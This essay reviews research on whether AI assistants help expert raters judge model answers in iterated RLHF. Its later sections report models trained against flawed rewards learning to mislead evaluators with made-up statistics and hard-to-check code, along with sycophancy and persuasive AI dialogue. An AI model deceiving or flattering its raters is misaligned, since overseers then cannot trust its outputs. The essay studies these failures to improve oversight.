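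Every form of assistance made raters slower. Search results alone added the most time, and evidence also added a lot. The earlier worked example assumed instead that an assistant would cut an expert's time to a third. By the same formula, raising accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3% is worthwhile only if each rating takes less than about 1.8 times as long.

### Practice removed the benefit

The study's highest score, 91.3%, came from a further round in which people saw search results and evidence for the low-confidence sentences. There were now enough ratings for a majority vote, which was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. The researchers compared this with the 89.3% they had reached with unaided raters from the first round.

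The comparison isn't entirely fair to the unaided raters, because everyone from the earlier rounds could join the new one and many of the assisted raters had already practised the task. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the high score. They then ran a third set of experiments with the same, more experienced pool, this time including an unaided group.

| What practised raters saw | Accuracy after routing |
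|---|---|
| No assistance | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

On the low-confidence sentences, individual accuracy without help had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, slightly higher than less practised raters had reached with evidence. Evidence no longer measurably changed accuracy, and showing everything, including the confidence score, lowered individual accuracy to 70.0%. About half of the earlier two-point improvement after routing therefore appeared without an assistant, and some of the rest may have come from collecting more votes per sentence.

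"Practice" may not be the whole explanation either. The study compares groups rather than following the same people over time, so better raters may have been more likely to come back. Some raters had also used the assistant in earlier rounds and might have learned from it where to look for evidence.

An appendix describes a separate attempt to improve ratings by paying for accuracy. Raters who were right at least 80% of the time received a bonus equal to their hourly pay. Without assistance, the bonus raised accuracy only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be chance. On sentences where the AI was wrong, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%, so the extra effort may have helped on harder cases.

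The bonus did not prevent over-reliance. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Raters who saw only evidence were 73.3% accurate without the bonus and 72.4% accurate with it. Their advantage over unaided raters shrank from 6.0 points to 3.5 with the bonus and was no longer statistically significant. This is weak evidence that motivated raters need assistance less, because the trial did not show that the drop was more than chance.

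### What practice and pay imply for experts

Experts may be more like the practised raters than the new ones. They already know what to look for, and a bad suggestion can do more harm when a rater's unaided judgement is good. An assistant that looks useful in a trial with crowdworkers might therefore fail to help pharmacists, or make their ratings worse.

However, the raters were practising web-based fact-checking, which is also what the assistant was built to do. A pharmacist may know a lot about drug interactions and still be slow to find the one recent trial that contradicts an answer, so help with searching could remain useful to them for longer. The sentences also stayed the same while the raters improved, whereas answers in iterated RLHF may become harder to judge.

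Under the two-stage schedule, if experts work unaided for three iterations and receive an assistant in the fourth, a rise in accuracy could come from practice rather than the assistant. A developer can separate the two effects by having equally experienced experts do the unassisted audit in the same iteration.

The bonus results suggest that paying experts well won't make it safe to show them verdicts. Hiding the verdict until they have recorded their own judgement is also worth testing.

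### What happens when the AI is better

The most useful broader evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

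When people alone outperformed the AI, people and AI together did better than either alone, beating the people by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI.

One set of experiments shows this especially clearly because it used the same interface for two tasks, and the AI was 73% accurate on both. People detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so the team did worse than the AI alone. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust advice about it.

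That is encouraging for experts as long as they are still better than the assistant. But the two-stage schedule introduces assistance later, when the assistant may have improved along with the policy model. If the assistant is more accurate than the experts by then, giving experts the final say could easily lower the average quality of the labels. Developers might still want experts to catch mistakes that the assistant and policy model share, but they shouldn't assume this will improve overall accuracy. One way around this is to use routing to find cases where people are still more accurate, even if the AI is more accurate overall.

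Across the review, neither the type of participant nor whether the AI gave explanations or showed its confidence made a significant difference. The type of task made a statistically significant difference. Combining people and AI lowered performance on tasks where people chose between fixed options, but on tasks where they created something there was a small gain that could have been chance. Only 34 of the 370 measurements came from creative tasks.

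Picking the better of two answers is a choice between fixed options, whereas writing a critique or correcting a dose is more like creating something. The review therefore gives slight support to asking assisted experts to edit answers as well as compare them. Few of the experiments could have used anything like current language models, so I wouldn't rely much on the exact effect sizes.

### A wider test of routing

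*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested whether the fact-checking result would hold on other kinds of work. The 1,886 questions covered specialist knowledge, long documents, factual claims and deception. More than 420 people from Prolific took part, and the AI was GPT-5-mini.

Routing barely improved on the AI's score. After the researchers set aside one group of factual questions that were too easy for the AI, the AI scored 68.9% on the test questions and people's majority votes scored 49.9%. The best way of combining the two scored 69.3%. The trial was far too small to distinguish a gain of 0.4 points from no gain.

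People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so giving people exactly those questions could have raised accuracy nearly nine points above the AI's own. The AI's confidence didn't identify those questions well. On the deception tasks, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. This is discouraging because people and the AI detected different things on those tasks. In one set of conversations, people tended to detect social manipulation, while the AI detected technical threats.

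The researchers also tried two forms of assistance on questions where the AI was least confident. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had answered incorrectly, though the second increase could have been due to chance.

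Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance. The Google DeepMind study used a stricter test, which was whether people did worse with assistance than alone. That did not happen here. Showing two answers may have limited the damage because the second was sometimes right when the first was wrong. But people tended to anchor on the first suggestion, so a developer using this format should probably randomise the order.

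In the other form of assistance, the AI split each question into smaller ones, answered them, and passed those it was unsure about to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories, lowered it by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions, and made no difference on deception tasks. When a conversation in a deception task was about gardening, for instance, the AI wrote sub-questions about gardening but none about whether the chatbot was behaving suspiciously.

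Experts might do much better on the science questions, since lay raters may have had little chance of answering even the sub-questions. Xu and colleagues say that results could look very different with experts. The deception problem is harder to solve by hiring experts, because if the assistant leaves out the important sub-question, an expert who answers only the remaining ones will miss it too.

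### Debate between stronger models

Debate was one of the least successful forms of assistance in the Google DeepMind study, but a newer trial is more favourable to it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used questions on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. They recruited 507 people without expertise in these subjects.

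Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false general belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which was false in half the sessions, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group had more room to improve because it started about ten points lower. With roughly 100 people in each group, the nine-point gap between their final scores could also be due to chance. Still, people moved toward the correct answer after reading a debate, which they had not done in the earlier study.

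The format may explain some of the difference. Each debate in the new trial had at most about 600 words, with three turns per side. The Google DeepMind version showed two complete fact-checking reports side by side, and its model had not been trained to argue both sides. Raters may have stopped reading the reports, and specialists with limited time might do the same.

Even after a debate, individuals were wrong more than 40% of the time. Combining several people's answers, with more weight on confident ones, brought accuracy to 65.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards. A developer who can afford several experts per answer may get better results by collecting their votes separately than by having them confer.

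Carro and colleagues also used AI systems as judges. Among judges given no prior belief about the subject, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. AI judges that respond so differently to debate are a poor guide to how people will use assistance.

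## Trials with professionals who use an AI assistant

Experts have less to gain from an assistant than newcomers do, but they should be better at spotting its mistakes. The closest published test of AI-assisted expert evaluation comes from OpenAI, which trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compared CriticGPT's critiques with those of contractors from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data.

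The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes to review each answer. They could run the code and look things up. That made them much closer to experts than the raters in the previous trials were, although some didn't know the software libraries involved.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

Ordinary answers are poor training material for a critic. Many contain no serious error, and when one does, the person grading the critique may not notice that the critic missed it. OpenAI therefore used planted flaws:

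1. A contractor edits a ChatGPT answer to add a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered code and aims for a bug that it misses in at least one of three attempts.
3. The same contractor ranks three AI critiques alongside their own description. They record whether each one caught the planted bug, missed other serious problems, invented a problem or complained about something trivial.
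4. A reward model learns to predict these rankings, and OpenAI trains the critic against it.
5. When the finished critic reviews an answer, a search procedure produces 28 candidate critiques. It picks the one with the highest total of reward-model score plus a bonus for each passage the critique flags.

A larger bonus in the last step produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also invent more.

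Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, at least when GPT-4 graded them in place of humans. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because contractors often disagreed about which critique was better when there was no known bug. A developer who hopes to train an assistant using data from the stage when experts work without AI help should probably have those experts insert some errors as well as judge answers.

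### People alone, the critic alone and the team

On planted bugs, contractors preferred AI critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and the AI critic caught many more of the bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and less to missing knowledge or the difficulty of the bugs. They also thought some people could surely beat the model.

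The second test used bugs that ChatGPT produced by itself and that an earlier contractor caught. These were easier for people to find. In the team condition, OpenAI pre-filled each contractor's review with the critic's comments, which the contractor could keep, edit, delete or add to.

| Who wrote the critique | Serious problems covered | Invented or trivial problems | Preferred to a critique by a person alone |
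|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Fewest | Fewest | – |
| CriticGPT alone | More | Most | 62.8% |
| Person with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT | In between | 60.4% |

Other contractors made these comparisons without knowing who had written each critique. The published margins of error are about 2.4 points, so the last column doesn't show whether adding a person to the critic improved the critique overall. The person helped mainly by removing false claims.

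Contractors often kept or deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own. Given a ready-made list, they seem to have checked it more than they searched for other bugs, so they could easily have missed any bug that wasn't on it.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one annotator had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When the critic flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating in 6% of cases. Some of that difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some contractors may also have believed a problem the critic had invented. Even so, experienced contractors clearly missed a lot in their first ratings.

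### Choosing the correct program

Finding more bugs helps RLHF only if it leads to better choices between answers. McAleese and colleagues tested this on difficult competition programming problems. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Some contractors also saw an AI critique of each solution.

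The critiques did not significantly help the contractors. This is the least encouraging result for the second stage of the schedule, because the task closely resembles what a rater does in RLHF and the contractors found it hard without help.

The test used an early critic without the search procedure, and only one critique per solution. OpenAI had generated many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, so far more effort went into producing a convincing wrong answer than into checking it. A developer could run the critic for longer. Current critics are also much stronger, but so are the models whose code they review.

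OpenAI did not train a policy model on the assisted judgements, because running separate RLHF programmes with and without the critic would have cost too much. McAleese and colleagues therefore had to assume that catching more bugs would eventually produce a better model. They acknowledged that a critic could introduce consistent new biases into the labels, which might make RLHF worse.

### From CriticGPT to routine code review

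In June 2024, OpenAI announced in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* that it was starting to build similar critics into its RLHF labelling. It also warned that some answers would be too complex for an expert to judge even with help.

Eighteen months later, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) said that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Its replacement can read an entire codebase and run the code. OpenAI uses it to review its own engineers' proposed changes, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

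The new reviewer puts fewer false alarms ahead of catching every bug, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves a pharmacist 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to losing 20 minutes. The comment is worth showing if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being correct. If it concerns a dangerous dose and catching the error is worth 300 minutes, the threshold falls to about 9%. An assistant for experts should therefore be much more willing to raise doubtful points about safety than doubtful points about style.

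OpenAI's engineers changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. For code written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 46%. These numbers show that professionals find the tool useful, but they don't measure how accurate its comments are, since an engineer may follow a mistaken one, or how many bugs it missed. Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams will treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

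### Physicians who could consult GPT-4

Medicine has randomised trials that compare professionals with and without AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports one in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two graders scored the answers without knowing which group the physician was in.

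The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The estimated benefit of access was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful improvement. But it suggests that physicians gained little from the model's apparent advantage, which fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that human-AI teams often do worse than the AI alone when the AI is better. Physicians with access spent an estimated 82 seconds less per case, but this difference could have been chance.

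One explanation is that the physicians didn't know how to get good answers from GPT-4. In the model-alone runs, a researcher entered the case with a prompt the team had refined in advance, while the physicians chose their own prompts. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a later randomised trial, tried to address this problem by giving clinicians a custom version of GPT-4 with instructions for collaborating on a diagnosis. A developer can go further because it controls the rating interface and can run the same tested prompt on every answer.

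The other possible explanation is that some physicians saw the correct diagnosis from GPT-4 and kept their own wrong one. This is more worrying for RLHF, because a better prompt wouldn't fix it and a rater who did the same would mark down the better answer. The scores don't show how often this happened.

Professionals can also rely too much on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians even though they had training in AI literacy. Sánchez considers this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that teaching experts about AI won't prevent over-reliance.

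### Better results on detection

AI has helped professionals more when the task is to find something in an image. The largest trial in Sánchez's review randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to AI-supported reading or the standard reading by two people. In another trial, with 685 patients, an AI system pointed out possible growths during colonoscopy, and researchers measured how often the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer.

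| Task | Professionals alone | Professionals with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written diagnostic cases, median score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Breast cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 | – |
| Colonoscopies that found an adenoma | 40.4% | 54.8% | – |

AI support also reduced the work of reading the breast scans by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group. This is a good check because it doesn't depend on the scan readers' judgment. Developers rarely have a comparable check on a model's answers.

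The benefit may be smaller for people with a lot of experience. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after they used an AI system. Among doctors who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Among those who had done more than 1,000, it went from 28.3% to 26.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. Similarly, evidence from the assistant stopped helping practised fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study.

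### Diagnosing a patient and judging an answer

Judging a model's answer involves both detection and open-ended reasoning. A pharmacist who checks an answer for a wrong dose or a missing warning is doing something like detection. Deciding whether the recommended treatment makes sense for a particular patient is closer to the reasoning in Goh and colleagues' cases.

Unlike a physician making a diagnosis, a rater doesn't have to think of the right answer. Someone who would never have considered a rare disease may recognise that it fits once an answer names it. The 74% score could therefore understate how well the same physicians would judge AI-written diagnoses.

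A physician with a new case starts from the patient's symptoms and test results, while a rater starts with a fluent answer that already contains a conclusion. That answer is in effect a first piece of AI advice, and the assistant adds a second. If the policy model and the assistant make the same mistake, the rater has to disagree with both to catch it. Goh and colleagues suggest that a chatbot might help more if it pointed out findings that don't fit the proposed diagnoses, which is what a good critic would do for a rater.

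Many medical questions have no single right answer, so researchers also need a way to score judgements without one. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a randomised trial with 92 physicians, used five cases and scoring rubrics that experts had agreed on through a Delphi process, a structured way of reaching consensus over several rounds. Developers could have experts agree on rubrics for a small set of difficult answers in the same way, then ask experts to judge those answers with and without an assistant.

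### Losing the ability to work unaided

The unassisted audit depends on experts who can still judge answers well without the assistant. Sánchez reports a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues that raises doubts about whether experts keep that ability. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors had started using AI routinely. The share that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

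Loss of skill is one possible reason, but the study compared two periods without random assignment. Patients in the later period might have had fewer adenomas, or the clinics might have been busier. Doctors might also have used AI for the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas, which would leave fewer to find in the unaided procedures. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a reason for further research.

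Pedersen and colleagues' Norwegian trial found no such loss. After the clinics removed the AI system, the less experienced doctors found polyps in 36.3% of procedures, compared with 31.9% at the start. Most of that difference disappeared when the analysis adjusted for which doctor did each procedure, because three doctors with low detection rates did few procedures in the last phase. Experienced doctors found polyps in 27.2% of procedures, compared with 28.3% at the start.

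This is useful counter-evidence because each doctor served as their own comparison. But the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in the 2025 study. The trial also counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding smaller ones. And since AI hadn't clearly helped the experienced doctors, they may never have relied on it much.

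Neither study involved judging text, so it is unclear whether expert raters might lose skill, or how quickly. Most of the doctors in the Norwegian trial used AI for about 100 to 300 procedures, while a full-time rater might work with an assistant for thousands of judgements.

If skill does decline, the audit could give misleading results. Suppose experts find 60% of planted flaws alone and 65% with an assistant. A year later, they find 48% alone and 60% with it. The assistant's apparent benefit has grown from 5 points to 12, even though assisted experts now miss more flaws. A developer who looked only at that benefit would think that assistance was working better.

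The damage would be harder to detect in an audit without planted flaws. Experts used to looking where the assistant points may keep looking in the same places after it is switched off. Their unaided judgements would then agree with their assisted ones partly because the experts miss the same errors both times.

The simplest protection is to keep a few experts who never use the assistant and have them do the audits. A developer could also retest everyone on planted flaws of similar difficulty, to separate a loss of skill from the effect of harder answers. This would take some expert time, but much less than giving up assistance.

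### What experts caught in AI-written papers

Experts with enough time can still find serious problems in work by very capable AI systems. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to computing power for experiments, but couldn't see the papers. The original authors then reviewed its work.

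The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering, including literature searches and hundreds of experiments, and one of its minor findings interested the reviewers of the first paper. But the research was weak. For the second paper, the agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals to detect changes in its data. When these failed, it concluded that no such signal would help. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

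AI reviewers had noticed much of this too. In its own review of the second paper, the agent wrote that six hand-designed statistics could not establish such a broad conclusion. The AI reviews differed mostly in their priorities. They listed fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agent responded by adding caveats when it needed to change the research. One outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

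This suggests that in AI-assisted evaluation, an expert's most important contribution may be deciding which faults matter. Lists of critiques can help the expert decide, as long as the expert doesn't just count them. This role for experts also fits the CriticGPT results, where people were useful for removing bad comments but rarely added new ones.

However, the reviewers had unusual advantages. They had spent months on the same questions, and the detailed grading took days, far longer than a developer could spend on most training labels. They also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but two research questions are a very small sample.

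Both papers were also bad, so the study can't show how well either the experts or the AI reviewers distinguish good research from bad. A stronger test would mix AI-written papers with human-written ones of varying quality and hide who wrote them. Some experts would review the papers alone and others with an AI critique, and both groups would have enough time to check the experiments.

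## When training rewards what raters fail to notice

A policy model in iterated RLHF is trained on its raters' verdicts, so any error the raters tend to miss can spread from round to round. The agent that wrote those two papers had not been trained on the verdicts of the people who rejected them.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the policy model can't answer a question correctly, and at first 80% of its answers contain an obvious error and 20% contain a hidden one. The rater approves 10% of the answers with obvious errors and 80% of those with hidden errors. Each round of training multiplies each kind's share by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. The rater wrongly approves 24% of the answers at first, 57% after one round and 76% after two. The rater is as careful as before, but hidden errors have replaced most of the obvious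 ones.

Suppose the rater now works with one of two assistants. Assistant A cuts the approval rate of obvious errors from 10% to 2% but finds no hidden ones. Assistant B cuts the approval rate of hidden errors from 80% to 40% but doesn't help with obvious ones.

| Wrong answers that the rater approves | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 24% | 57% | 76% |
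| Assistant A (obvious errors only) | 18% | 73% | 80% |
| Assistant B (half the hidden errors) | 16% | 25% | 34% |

The assistants look about equally good at the start. After one round, a rater with assistant A does worse than a rater with no help, because A removes the obvious errors faster and the hidden ones spread sooner. An assistant that shares the policy model's blind spots behaves like A, and a trial on first-round answers would give little warning of this problem.

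The problem is usually less severe in real training, because the policy model writes some correct answers to most questions and raters approve those more often than wrong ones. The danger is greatest on questions at the limit of the model's ability, where developers such as Meta aim their new prompts as training goes on.

### An experiment with time-limited evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested for this effect with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their policy models had about 7 billion parameters and are now several generations old.

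In the first task, the model read passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, and for each question chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models, one based on people's judgements of this task and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. In the second task, the model wrote Python programs, and a program counted as correct if it passed every test for the problem (34 on average).

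For programming, the researchers used an automated training reward instead of human ratings. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward's correlation with people's ratings was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between two people's ratings.

The evaluators for the first task were freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The researchers hired 45 and kept 35, after dropping people with very low accuracy, particularly those who just agreed with the model. The remaining evaluators had three minutes per question. For programming, the researchers kept 10 of 20 students. Those 10 had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing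 which was which.

| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

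Nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes when evaluating programs written after RLHF. Reduced effort doesn't seem to be the cause, since they spent slightly longer on these programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

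On the reading task, the trained model made up more convincing statistics, picked quotations that seemed to support its answer, and no longer contradicted itself partway through an argument.

As a check, the researchers also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Accuracy rose, and wrong answers misled evaluators far less often than after ordinary RLHF. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

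### Why this doesn't test experts with time

Evaluators had three minutes with a passage that takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Even before RLHF, they were wrong more than 40% of the time on two-option questions, not much better than guessing. Most of them probably searched the passage for a few key phrases and relied on the model's argument for the rest.

The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. People could therefore judge these questions well when they had time to read, so the experiment mainly shows the effect of limited time. The contractors in OpenAI's CriticGPT study took about 50 minutes to review an answer, five times as long as the programmers had here.

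Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare evaluators of different ability. An expert with two hours would probably catch a made-up statistic or a program that fails on large inputs. But if the policy model's answers take days to check, that expert could end up in the same position as these evaluators. The time available relative to the time needed probably matters more than the evaluator's qualifications.

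### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one of the three settings, reran the experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

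One failed replication means that the 18 to 24 point increases are a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does, though it doesn't settle what would happen in the other two settings. A safer reading is that training a policy model hard against a bad reward can make its answers fool people more often. Neither study measured how bad the reward has to be for this to happen.

Flattery is further evidence of the same incentive. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis of Anthropic's preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training against reward models sometimes made answers more agreeable but less truthful. The paper also mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Experts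 may be harder to flatter about their own subject, but they could similarly prefer answers that repeat the accepted view in their field.

### Training on unreliable examples and comparisons

Before RLHF, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers written by people. When a task is too hard for people to judge answers reliably, the examples they write will often be wrong too. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studies what happens when both the examples and the judgments are unreliable.

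In most of the experiments, a small model stood in for the unreliable person. It wrote the training examples and chose between answers from a larger model, on school mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. Fine-tuning the larger model on these examples worked fairly well on its own, and made it more accurate than the small model. But several more rounds of direct preference optimisation, the method Meta used for Llama 3, added little or nothing and sometimes made the larger model worse.

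The researchers then replaced the unreliable comparisons in the mathematics task with perfect ones. Preference training now improved the model, even when the model had started from the faulty examples, so bad comparisons were a large part of the problem.

The explanation is a trade-off in the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A weak penalty let the model over-optimise against the comparers' mistakes, while a strong one kept it too close to the starting model, which had learned errors from the examples. Only a narrow range of settings gave any improvement. Anthropic's 2022 programme used a very weak penalty, which makes sense if raters are mostly right but gives little protection if they aren't.

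Ye and colleagues propose *iterative label refinement*, which uses the same comparisons to correct the examples:

1. Developers fine-tune a model on the current examples.
2. The model writes an alternative to each example.
3. A rater compares the two, and the developers replace the example if the rater prefers the alternative.
4. Developers fine-tune a new model on the corrected examples, and the cycle repeats.

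A small calculation helps to explain why this tolerates bad raters. Suppose 50% of the examples are correct, 60% of the model's alternatives are correct, and their errors are independent. Both are correct in 30% of pairs, and exactly one is correct in 50%. If the rater picks the correct one with probability p, the share of correct examples becomes:

30% + 50% × p

A rater who is right 70% of the time raises the share of correct examples from 50% to 65%. Choosing by coin toss still raises it to 55%, because the model's alternatives are better on average. The examples get worse only if the rater is right less than 40% of the time. This advantage disappears if the model has copied the mistakes in its examples, since both versions would then be wrong in the same way.

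Refinement beat preference training in all four simulated settings, but the gains were modest. With the smallest pair of models, accuracy on the mathematics task stayed between roughly 35% and 39%. Refinement also did better when the researchers had workers write examples and make comparisons under time limits for a 70-billion-parameter model.

The result suggests that if an audit shows experts can no longer compare answers reliably, a developer could have them replace or correct training examples instead of running more rounds of RLHF. A rater who consistently prefers one kind of wrong answer would still fill the examples with it, but the model would only imitate them and would not be rewarded for finding more extreme versions. The experiments did not include experts or a separate reward model, so they provide only indirect evidence about expert-rated iterated RLHF.

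### Persuasion by AI in conversation

Capable AI systems can also be very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated a UK policy proposal, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved opinions further than every human group did. On a 100-point scale, its lead was 8.2 points over ordinary participants, 5.9 over professional canvassers and 4.6 over elite debaters.

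In the fourth, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable.

The "experts" here were the persuaders, and the people they tried to persuade were ordinary survey participants, so the study doesn't show that AI can talk a pharmacist out of a correct judgement about a dose. The policy questions also had no right answer to check, the AI was instructed to persuade, and each discussion lasted about 14 minutes. A rater, by contrast, usually reads a fixed critique, can look up its claims and is paid to be accurate. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew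 more about an issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less).

How the AI persuaded people is more relevant to rating. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately. When the researchers made it write about as much as a debater, at a debater's speed, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than coached debaters.

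Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims they made was a very good predictor of persuasion, and the number of accurate claims was a weaker one. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

An assistant that lists twenty alleged faults could have a similar effect on a rater who has time to check five. Limiting it to a few short, checkable points seems sensible, although the experiment changed length and speed together, so it's unclear which mattered. A developer could test the limit by giving some experts three critiques and others twelve, with a few false ones in each set.

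### How often models make the same mistake

Whether an assistant shares the policy model's blind spots is partly measurable. Suppose the policy model gives a wrong answer, and the assistant works out its own answer to compare. The assistant will wrongly approve if it makes the same mistake:

P(approves a wrong answer) = P(assistant is also wrong) × P(same wrong answer, if both are wrong)

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. If an assistant is also wrong on half of the policy model's errors, 60% agreement means it approves 30% of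 those errors. If it picked wrong answers at random, it would approve about 17%.

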